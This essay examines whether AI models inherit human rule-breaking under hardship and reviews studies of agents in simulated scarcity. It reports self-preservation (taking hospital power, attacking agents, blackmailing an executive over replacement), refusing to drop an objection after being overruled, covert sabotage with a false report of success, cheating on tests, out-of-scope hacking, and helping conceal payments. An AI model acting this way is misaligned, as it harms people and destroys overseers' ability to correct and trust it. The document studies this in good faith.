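Developers can also write down how a system should behave and train it to comply. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, does this with a document it calls a constitution. According to *Claude's new constitution*, the document explains the reasons for its values, and Anthropic treats it as the final authority on how Claude should behave. Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) reports that an earlier version focused more on explicit principles and less on judging each situation.

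Written principles give a machine the values people profess, which seem more stable than their conduct. But a language model learns what words like "honest" mean from human writing. If writers usually treat a lie told to keep a job as forgivable, the model's idea of honesty may already include that exception.

#### Extrapolating what people would want

Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that a powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were. Such an AI would not copy conduct that people regret. Primo Levi was still ashamed forty years later that he had not shared his water with Daniele, so a machine following his considered wishes would presumably share it. The machine would also keep any exception to a moral rule that he still thought right on reflection.

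Basing machine values on what people would conclude after reflection deals with the fragility argument better in principle than the other methods, but nobody can carry out the procedure. A machine would have to predict those conclusions from the same ambiguous evidence of what people say and do. People may also disagree after reflection, as Frankl and Herling did when they reached almost opposite conclusions about the camps.

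*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* proposes a scientific alternative. It uses "should" to mean what people tend to judge, for evolutionary reasons, that one should do. This is easier to study than an imagined process of reflection. But if people have evolved to judge selfishness less harshly in a famine, a machine would learn that as well.

### Writing that condemns the lapse

Human writing records both moral lapses and how people judged them. A model that reads about Dudley and Stephens learns that starving men killed a boy and that a court called it murder. Sornette and colleagues answer that people often know a norm and break it anyway. But people do so because of pressures such as need, exhaustion and fear, and it is not obvious that a machine would have the same difficulty.

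Writing is also an unreliable record of what people do. After disasters, people tell many stories of looting, often where none took place, so a model may learn to overestimate how quickly people turn on each other. But starving people seldom write, and those who survived the camps by harming others had reason to keep quiet. The written record a model learns from may therefore make people's conduct under hardship look better or worse than it was. Developers can change what a model learns by choosing its training data. Marks and colleagues, for example, recommend adding admirable AI characters.

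### Machines do not go hungry

Hunger changed the Minnesota volunteers' bodies, which made them irritable and impulsive. A machine has no body to starve and no children to feed, so much of what drives people to break rules cannot affect it directly.

A model could copy how people behave under hardship without sharing the cause of that behaviour. If it has learned that frightened characters lie, it may lie when its own situation resembles theirs. *The persona selection model* says that AI assistants often appear to express frustration when they struggle with a task, although nobody explicitly trained them to. Anthropic's *Persona selection model* goes further, saying that the company would not know how to train an assistant that was not human-like.

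A machine with goals can also be short of something it needs, such as time, computing power or permission. Instrumental convergence is the idea that capable agents with very different aims would tend to seek resources and control, because these help with almost any aim. The economic model of cheating would then apply to a machine even though it doesn't get hungry, since a lie becomes more tempting the more it advances the goal. No person seems to have an aversion to lying strong enough to withstand every temptation. A designer could aim for one in a machine, but it is difficult to find a way to train it.

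Lacking a human body may give machines fewer needs, but it may also make them less kind. *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that warns against building superintelligence, suggests that our ancestors learned to predict other people by using their own brains as a model. We wince when someone else drops a rock on their toe because we partly imagine it happening to us. An AI has no human body and does not start with a human brain, so it could learn to predict pain without caring about it.

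This seems to conflict with Anthropic's view that AI assistants are human-like by default. But an assistant could talk and act like a person for different reasons than a person would. Its friendliness in ordinary conversation is weak evidence of how it would act under threat, so researchers have to test that directly.

### People as the only working example

In *Humans provide an untapped wealth of evidence about alignment* (2022), Alex Turner and Quintin Pope draw a more hopeful lesson from people. People are the only minds we know of that have human values, and they acquire them largely by learning. When a child grows up to care about a friend, and not just about the pleasure the friend gives, some process in the brain has produced that concern. Turner and Pope think researchers should find out how that process works before relying on theories about minds nobody has seen.

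The fragility argument does little to weaken their proposal, because the proposal uses people as evidence of how values form and doesn't require a machine to copy everything people do. The proposal also gives a reason to study the people who kept their commitments. If rescuers shared something in their upbringing that made their concern for strangers last, developers might be able to reproduce its effect.

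If Anyone Builds It doubts that developers could raise an AI like a child, because human culture shapes values only by interacting with human brains. It also argues that culture's effects depended partly on luck. For example, it credits Christian universalism with a role in ending slavery, and doubts that history would have gone the same way without it or a similar belief. Even with human brains and similar cultures, people differ a great deal in their values, whereas engineers want a process that gives the same result every time.

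This is a good reason not to expect a human upbringing to work on a machine, but it doesn't show that studying people is useless. Variation among people is the more serious problem. About 28% of the Kenyan players stayed honest during the crisis, which shows that a mind can do so, but an engineer would not want a process that failed with the other 72%.

### Values that evolution shaped

Dale and Saad raise a different doubt about human values, which would apply even if people never broke their commitments. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, our values have a similar origin, because natural selection favoured those that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, whether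 or not they were morally correct.

Some of these arguments are against all our values, and others are against only a few. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, for example, argue that evolution undermines self-interested values but not concern for everyone's good. On that view, a preference for one's own group could be a human value that machines should not copy.

During famines, people usually go on feeding close relatives after they have stopped feeding neighbours. Natural selection would favour this pattern. A commitment may survive hardship because it helped our ancestors reproduce, so its durability is not good evidence that a machine should adopt it.

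Critics object that such reasoning could also discredit many non-moral beliefs. Others reply that morality depends on human attitudes, so evolution had no independent moral truth to miss. Dale and Saad think this second reply may itself be open to debunking. They note that even an unsound debunking argument could lead an AI to change its values, though they do not claim that any such argument succeeds.

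They therefore think an AI should err on the side of changing too little, because a mistaken change could make a safe system dangerous, while a correct one would not be enough to make a dangerous system safe. They propose giving power to a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed. In one test they suggest, three members would receive false evidence that evolution explains our belief that early death is bad. Those members would then vote on whether to kill someone for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person was imaginary.

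A parliament might also help with lapses under pressure. If each of three members had an independent 20% chance of agreeing to a wrongful act, all three would agree only 0.8% of the time. But if they had learned the same weakness from the same human writing, all three might agree as often as 20% of the time. People also copy rule-breakers they can see. Dale and Saad suggest that members could vote without consulting each other to avoid groupthink.

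### Teaching ideals in place of conduct

If people's ideals are better than their behaviour, developers could teach machines the ideals. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Anthropic reports that training on examples of good behaviour was often not enough. Teaching the model to explain why some actions are better than others was more effective, as was giving it fuller descriptions of its own character. This suggests that machines learn values poorly from conduct alone, even when the conduct is good.

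Sornette and colleagues object that a model trained on sanitised morality would be unprepared for the situations where judgement matters most, like an immune system that developed in sterile isolation. This is a good argument against hiding human failures from a model, but developers can teach ideals without hiding those failures, for instance by showing a starving man's theft together with the arguments about whether it was wrong.

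They also object that nobody can say which ideals to teach, because morality changes with circumstances. They cite societies that abandoned old people in times of scarcity and thought it right, and the many democracies that quickly came to accept lockdowns and limits on privacy during the Covid-19 pandemic.

These examples show less than Sornette and colleagues suggest, because a change in conduct need not be a change in morality. People who accepted a lockdown may have thought that freedom of movement never included a right to spread a deadly disease, in which case they saw the lockdown as an exemption. In Abyei, relatives who let others starve felt ashamed afterwards, so they had not come to think it was right. Some moral disagreements are real and deep, but developers do not have to resolve all of them. *If Anyone Builds It* remarks that we can agree that an AI should not kill everyone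 without settling every question in moral philosophy.

### Rules that never bend

Developers could try to avoid the problem by training a machine to keep its rules whatever happens. Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* lists several advantages of clear rules. They make a system more predictable and violations easier to spot, and they make it harder to manipulate the system into behaving badly.

Some exceptions people make to moral rules are worth copying. Rescuers break into locked buildings to look for survivors, and most people would let a starving child take a loaf from a full shop. A machine that refused to help in either case would be more rigid than people and would act worse. It should learn justified exceptions without learning the excuses people make for themselves.

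One way to separate the human exceptions a machine should copy from those it should not is to ask whose need is at stake. Aquinas allows the hungry to take food because material goods exist to meet human needs. A machine that is about to fail a task or be switched off is not starving, so his argument does not justify its lying or stealing. Dale and Saad mention that some AI systems may turn out to have moral rights, which would complicate this. Unless they do, a machine could make exceptions for people in need and none for itself, which would avoid Lord Coleridge's worry about people judging their own case.

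A machine that bends rules for desperate people has to decide whom to believe. Suppose 1,000 people tell it that they are desperate and ask it to help them break a rule, but only 50 are telling the truth. If it always refuses, it fails those 50, and if it always agrees, it helps 950 liars. It can believe everyone without doing much harm when the rule protects a carton of eggs, but it should refuse everyone, including the 50 honest people, when the rule protects a city's water supply.

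## How AI agents behave under scarcity and threat

If AI systems learn from human writing that desperate people break rules, they might break rules themselves when they run short of something they need. Researchers have looked for this in language-model agents, which are AI systems that use a language model to take actions over many steps. They put the agents in simulated worlds where power or food is running out, or tell them that someone is about to shut them down, and record how often the agents steal, attack or deceive.

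### Power taken from hospitals

*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) describes a simulation called DECIDE-SIM, in which four copies of the same model try to survive for 13 turns. Each agent loses one unit of power a turn and shuts down when it has none left. It can draw on a shared battery, give power to another agent, or take ten units at a time from a city grid. The instructions forbid using the grid, because it supplies hospitals and homes and taking from it harms people.

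An agent needs about 12.5 units to last the whole game. In the scarce condition, each agent starts with 10 and the battery holds another 10, so all four survive if each takes 2.5. In the other two conditions, agents start with 15 or 30 units and need no more. These two conditions test whether agents harm people even when their own survival does not depend on it.

They ran 11 models ten times in each condition. The table shows how often the four agents together used the grid in an average run, for seven of the models.

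| Model | Starting with 30 units | Starting with 15 | Starting with 10 | Agents surviving when they started with 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 45% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 40% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 68% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 70B) | 18.0 | 23.2 | 21.0 | 98% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.7 | 27.6 | 31.3 | 100% |
| o4-mini | 26.6 | 30.8 | 34.2 | 100% |
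| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.7 | 34.3 | 36.0 | 100% |

Mohammadi and Yavari sort the models into three overlapping types. Ethical models, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, almost never used the grid. Exploitative models, such as o4-mini, used it heavily in every condition. Context-dependent models used it more when power was scarce. Qwen 2.5 72B is classed as both exploitative and context-dependent. No type was cooperative, since agents hardly ever gave each other power. More than half of the Claude 3.5 Haiku agents shut down in the scarce condition, although an equal split of the battery would have saved them all.

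The context-dependent models used the grid 18 times or more per run even when they had over twice the power they needed. They therefore had little ethical conduct to abandon under pressure, although the researchers conclude that they abandoned it. Need also explains little of the increase in grid use as power became scarcer. For Qwen, o4-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, more than half of the increase came between the 30-unit and 15-unit conditions, and in both, every agent could have survived without taking anything. On turn 5 of one run, a Gemini agent with 16 units described its power as "dangerously low", although it needed power for at most nine more turns.

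The Kenyans who lied about coins before the pandemic were not in crisis either, but they could spend what they gained, whereas spare power was worthless to these agents once the game ended.

### Simulated guilt

Mohammadi and Yavari then tried to restrain Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen 2.5 72B with something like a conscience. After an agent used the grid, the researchers told it in its next description of the situation that it felt strong guilt and an impulse to put things right. After it gave or received power, or joined the others at a discussion table, they told it that it felt satisfied and connected to the group.

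In the scarce condition, these messages cut Gemini's use of the grid from 36.0 to 8.2 times a run, and Qwen's from 31.3 to 6.9. Adding a record of past guilt cut it further, to 5.7 for Gemini and 3.9 for Qwen. Some agents apologised, called meetings or tried to give power away. Most of the reduction came from the guilt messages. Gemini used the grid 33.1 times without them, but only 8.8 times without the satisfaction messages. Guilt arrived only after an agent had used the grid, so it could not prevent a first offence, and Qwen's 3.9 uses average about one for each of its four agents.

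The researchers argue that this method works better than telling agents in advance that using the grid will make them feel guilty. When power was scarce, it clearly worked better for Qwen, which still used the grid 20.8 times a run after the advance warning. The warning worked about as well for Gemini, with 8.5 uses a run, and slightly better for both models when power was plentiful. Both methods are text that the agent reads, so the main difference between them may be timing.

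Some agents that had read the warning planned to use the grid first and make amends later. Their plans resemble the excuses that, according to Sykes and Matza, young offenders prepare before they break a rule.

### How much the prompt matters

Agents in DECIDE-SIM were told that survival was their primary goal. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, told their agents that they would die without energy, but did not tell them to avoid dying. The researchers based their simulation on Sugarscape, a classic model of simple agents competing for resources. The agents moved around a grid collecting energy, and could share it, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy.

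In the harshest test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no other energy within reach. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. One agent told its target, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." The other five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials.

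The paper reports attack rates above 80% "in the strongest models", but only GPT-4o passed 80%. All the percentages are multiples of one-sixth, which suggests that each model had only six trials. GPT-4o's rate fell to 17% when the researchers added a sentence saying that the agent was a player in a simulation game. If each model had six trials, GPT-4o's attacks fell from five to one, a difference that narrowly misses statistical significance on a standard exact test.

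Another experiment by Masumori and Ikegami casts doubt on their view that the models absorbed a survival instinct from human writing. They told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a poisoned area that would soon kill them. GPT-4o obeyed in only a third of trials. This fits a survival instinct, but an agent that expects to die on the way may also refuse because it could not complete the task. Gemini 2.5 Pro walked into the poison every time, although it had killed to stay alive in half its trials, and a single drive to survive would not produce both results.

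In *Survival Games*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) placed a robot servant and two simulated humans in an isolated town with 15 units of food each. They told the robot in its prompt that avoiding death was always its top priority and that it was able to rob people. Over three runs per model, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.3 ethical violations per run, and GPT-4o committed none.

These results are weak evidence about the effects of hunger. Of R1's 4.3 violations, 3.7 were spying, which included watching a neighbour for chances to get food, and none was theft. The robots also starved within about three days on average because they failed to eat, with more than half their food left.

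A second test came closer to real need. Chen and colleagues gave the robot no food, its owner 10 units and the other resident 100, and collected ten plans for the robot's first day. R1's plans contained 36 violations, including 17 thefts, while o4-mini's contained two and DeepSeek-V3's none. On Aquinas's view, a starving person might be allowed to take food from a neighbour with 100 units, so a model that planned this may have been copying a defensible human exception to the rule against theft. Adding an ethics prompt eliminated all the violations.

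Prompts could also make conduct much worse. In a version where the simulation automatically fed any agent that had food, GPT-4o committed no violations with ordinary instructions but 244 with instructions designed to defeat its safeguards.

### Tests of newer models

Developers have since replaced the models tested in all three simulations, and nobody seems to have rerun them with the leading models of 2026. The attack rates and violation counts are therefore poor guides to how current agents would behave.

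The closest recent tests put agents under a different kind of pressure. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, ran 12 models in a fictional AI laboratory. In the scenario, the agent has objected to an experiment that would remove a model's ability to report on itself, and the project leader has overruled the objection. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11. In one run it replaced the approved data with zeros, so that the experiment would do nothing, and then reported success. Kimi K2.6 secretly interfered once. The other ten models all blocked or changed the experiment in some runs, but always openly. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 13 of 20 runs.

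These agents seem to have acted on a moral objection. They were not short of anything, so they were more like a person who breaks a rule on principle than one who breaks it out of need. Firmer values might not have helped, because the agents misbehaved by holding on to a concern after the project leader had told them to drop it.

Agents sometimes misbehaved even when they faced no pressure or threat themselves. In one such scenario, GPT-5.5 helped a company founder hide a $35,000 personal payment from investors.

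The researchers searched for situations that would produce misconduct, and tested mainly on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro while adjusting the laboratory scenario. The results show that misconduct can occur in 2026 models, but they are not a basis for ranking the models or estimating how often it happens in ordinary use.

### Why the agents misbehaved

An AI agent that misbehaves in a simulated shortage may be continuing a story. Science fiction is full of threatened machines that turn on people, and a prompt about a robot starving in an isolated town could easily read like the opening of such a story. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) give a similar explanation for why older Claude models blackmailed people in tests. They think safety training had not covered such situations, so the models treated the prompt as a dramatic story and fell back on what they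 had learned about fictional AIs. Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this account. Researchers could test it further by presenting the same shortage as a dull accounting task, which should reduce misbehavior if the model is acting out a story.

An AI agent may also misbehave because it does not believe anyone can be hurt, but the evidence for this is mixed. GPT-4o attacked less when the prompt called the simulation a game, and in Anthropic's 2025 blackmail tests Claude misbehaved more when it said the situation was real. Gemini 3.1 Pro concealed its interference in 7 of the 12 runs where it said it might be in a test and in 4 of the 8 where it did not, a difference too small to mean much.

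In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, and they discounted evidence that the systems were real. Perhaps a model that suspects it is being tested avoids conduct that examiners would obviously condemn, such as blackmail, but does what the exercise seems to allow, such as hacking. To find out, researchers would need to vary how convincing the setting is and what the exercise appears to permit, keeping everything else the same.

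A simpler explanation is that a model told to survive may take power because power helps it survive, not because it is copying people. That would explain some of the conduct in DECIDE-SIM and *Survival Games*, whose prompts put survival first. It explains less well why agents kept taking power they did not need, unless they were very cautious or bad at arithmetic. If this explanation is right, misconduct should fall sharply when researchers remove the instruction to survive or make clear that the agent already has enough power.

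The explanation most relevant to the fragility argument is that models have learned the conditions under which people break rules. If so, their misconduct should depend on things that matter to people but have no bearing on the goal. For example, Sharma and colleagues found that participants cheated less when their deprivation seemed deserved. Researchers could tell some agents that they had wasted their power and others that someone had stolen it. An agent acting only to survive should take power from the grid equally often in both cases, while one that copied people should do so more often after a theft.

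A model could do several of these things at once, and researchers cannot tell them apart by counting violations. Researchers can learn more by examining the model's internals or by changing what it learns.

### Representations of desperation

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues looked for representations of emotion inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotions, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about characters feeling that emotion. They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories, averaged it for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all emotions. This left a pattern of activity characteristic of each emotion, such as fear, calm or desperation.

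The patterns responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user reported taking a painkiller, the fear pattern grew stronger as the stated dose rose to a dangerous level, even though nothing else in the message changed. The researchers could also strengthen or weaken a pattern artificially, a technique called steering, and observe how the model's behaviour changed.

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a blackmail test in which a model acted as a company's email assistant. The model learned that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. The desperation pattern surged as the model considered how little time it had left and decided on blackmail. An early, unreleased version of the model blackmailed in 22% of trials. Strengthening the desperation pattern raised the rate to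 72%, while strengthening the calm pattern lowered the rate. The released version rarely resorts to blackmail.

Desperation had a similar effect on programming tasks that could not be completed honestly. The desperation pattern grew stronger with each failed attempt and peaked when the model considered a shortcut that would pass the tests without solving the problem. Strengthening the pattern made the model cheat more, sometimes while its written reasoning remained calm and methodical, so a supervisor who read only that reasoning could have missed the cause. The pattern also became active during a long coding session when the model noticed that it was using up its token budget (the amount of text it could process), which is a real but mild shortage for a machine.

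Compared with the simulations, this is better evidence that models learn from people how desperation affects conduct. The patterns come from the first stage of training, which uses mostly human writing, though later training changes when they become active. Steering shows that a pattern can cause misconduct when researchers strengthen it, but not how much it causes normally. Other emotions also mattered; weakening the nervousness pattern, for example, increased blackmail, perhaps by making the model less hesitant.

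The effect may also vary between models. *Gemotions* repeated the method on Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google. The model blackmailed in 86 of 100 trials without steering, 89 when steered toward desperation and 82 when steered toward calm. These differences are in the expected direction but could easily be chance, and the high unsteered rate left little room for an increase.

Sofroniew and colleagues stress that their findings do not show that the model feels anything. They also found no lasting emotional state in its activity. The patterns mostly reflect what is relevant to the text the model is processing or about to write, and the desperation pattern subsided once the model went back to ordinary emails. Hunger made the Minnesota volunteers irritable for months, while a model's desperation pattern may last only a few sentences, which is still long enough for the model to send a threat.

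### Whether training carries over to new situations

Kutasov and colleagues tried to train this kind of misconduct out of Claude. In tests that gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of trials on average. The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 similar cases in which an assistant resisted the temptation, which lowered the rate only to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this material.

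They got the same improvement by training on conversations in which a person faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. The assistant was under no threat in these conversations and could do wrong only by advising badly. This training used 3 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read), compared with 85 million for the larger set of test-like cases. The result depended on the quality of the advice. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the rate was 19%.

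Training on test-like cases and training on advice produced similar scores on the original tests but different results in a separate, broader audit. Training on test-like cases did not reduce misconduct in the audit, and the model trained on advice did best. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like cases before releasing it, almost never blackmailed anyone in the blackmail test. That result alone would have made it seem safer than it was, because it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

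In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and on fiction about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories did not focus on blackmail, and many showed characters staying composed in difficult conversations. This supports the idea that some of the original misconduct came from what the model had read about AIs. The benefits of such documents also lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions.

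Kutasov and colleagues used a limited set of tests, mostly on older and smaller models, and they say they cannot rule out harmful conduct that the tests would miss. They also found that after training on its constitution, the model still answered differently when asked about Claude's beliefs than when asked about its own. It had apparently learned facts about the character without fully adopting it. They add that their methods might not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

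Together, these findings suggest that machine values can be sturdier than the human conduct they came from, but developers cannot assume they are. A model trained on countless accounts of desperate people breaking rules went from misbehaving in 22% of trials to about 1%, so it did not have to keep the weaknesses in those accounts. But training on test-like cases achieved the same low rate without reducing misconduct in the broader audit. The rate alone therefore does not show how a model would behave in an emergency unlike anything in its training or the tests, just as years of honesty in comfortable conditions do not show whether a person would lie when hungry.

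Even in familiar situations, a clean record does not rule out lapses. If a model behaved well in all of 1,000 independent trials, its true rate of misconduct could still be as high as about 0.3%.

Kutasov and colleagues tested threats of shutdown and conflicts over goals, not shortages of food or power. A more direct test would run the same model through DECIDE-SIM before and after training it to give ethical advice, with no training on shortages of any kind. If the trained model then left the hospital grid alone when its power ran low, it would have applied a principle to a hardship it had not been trained on.
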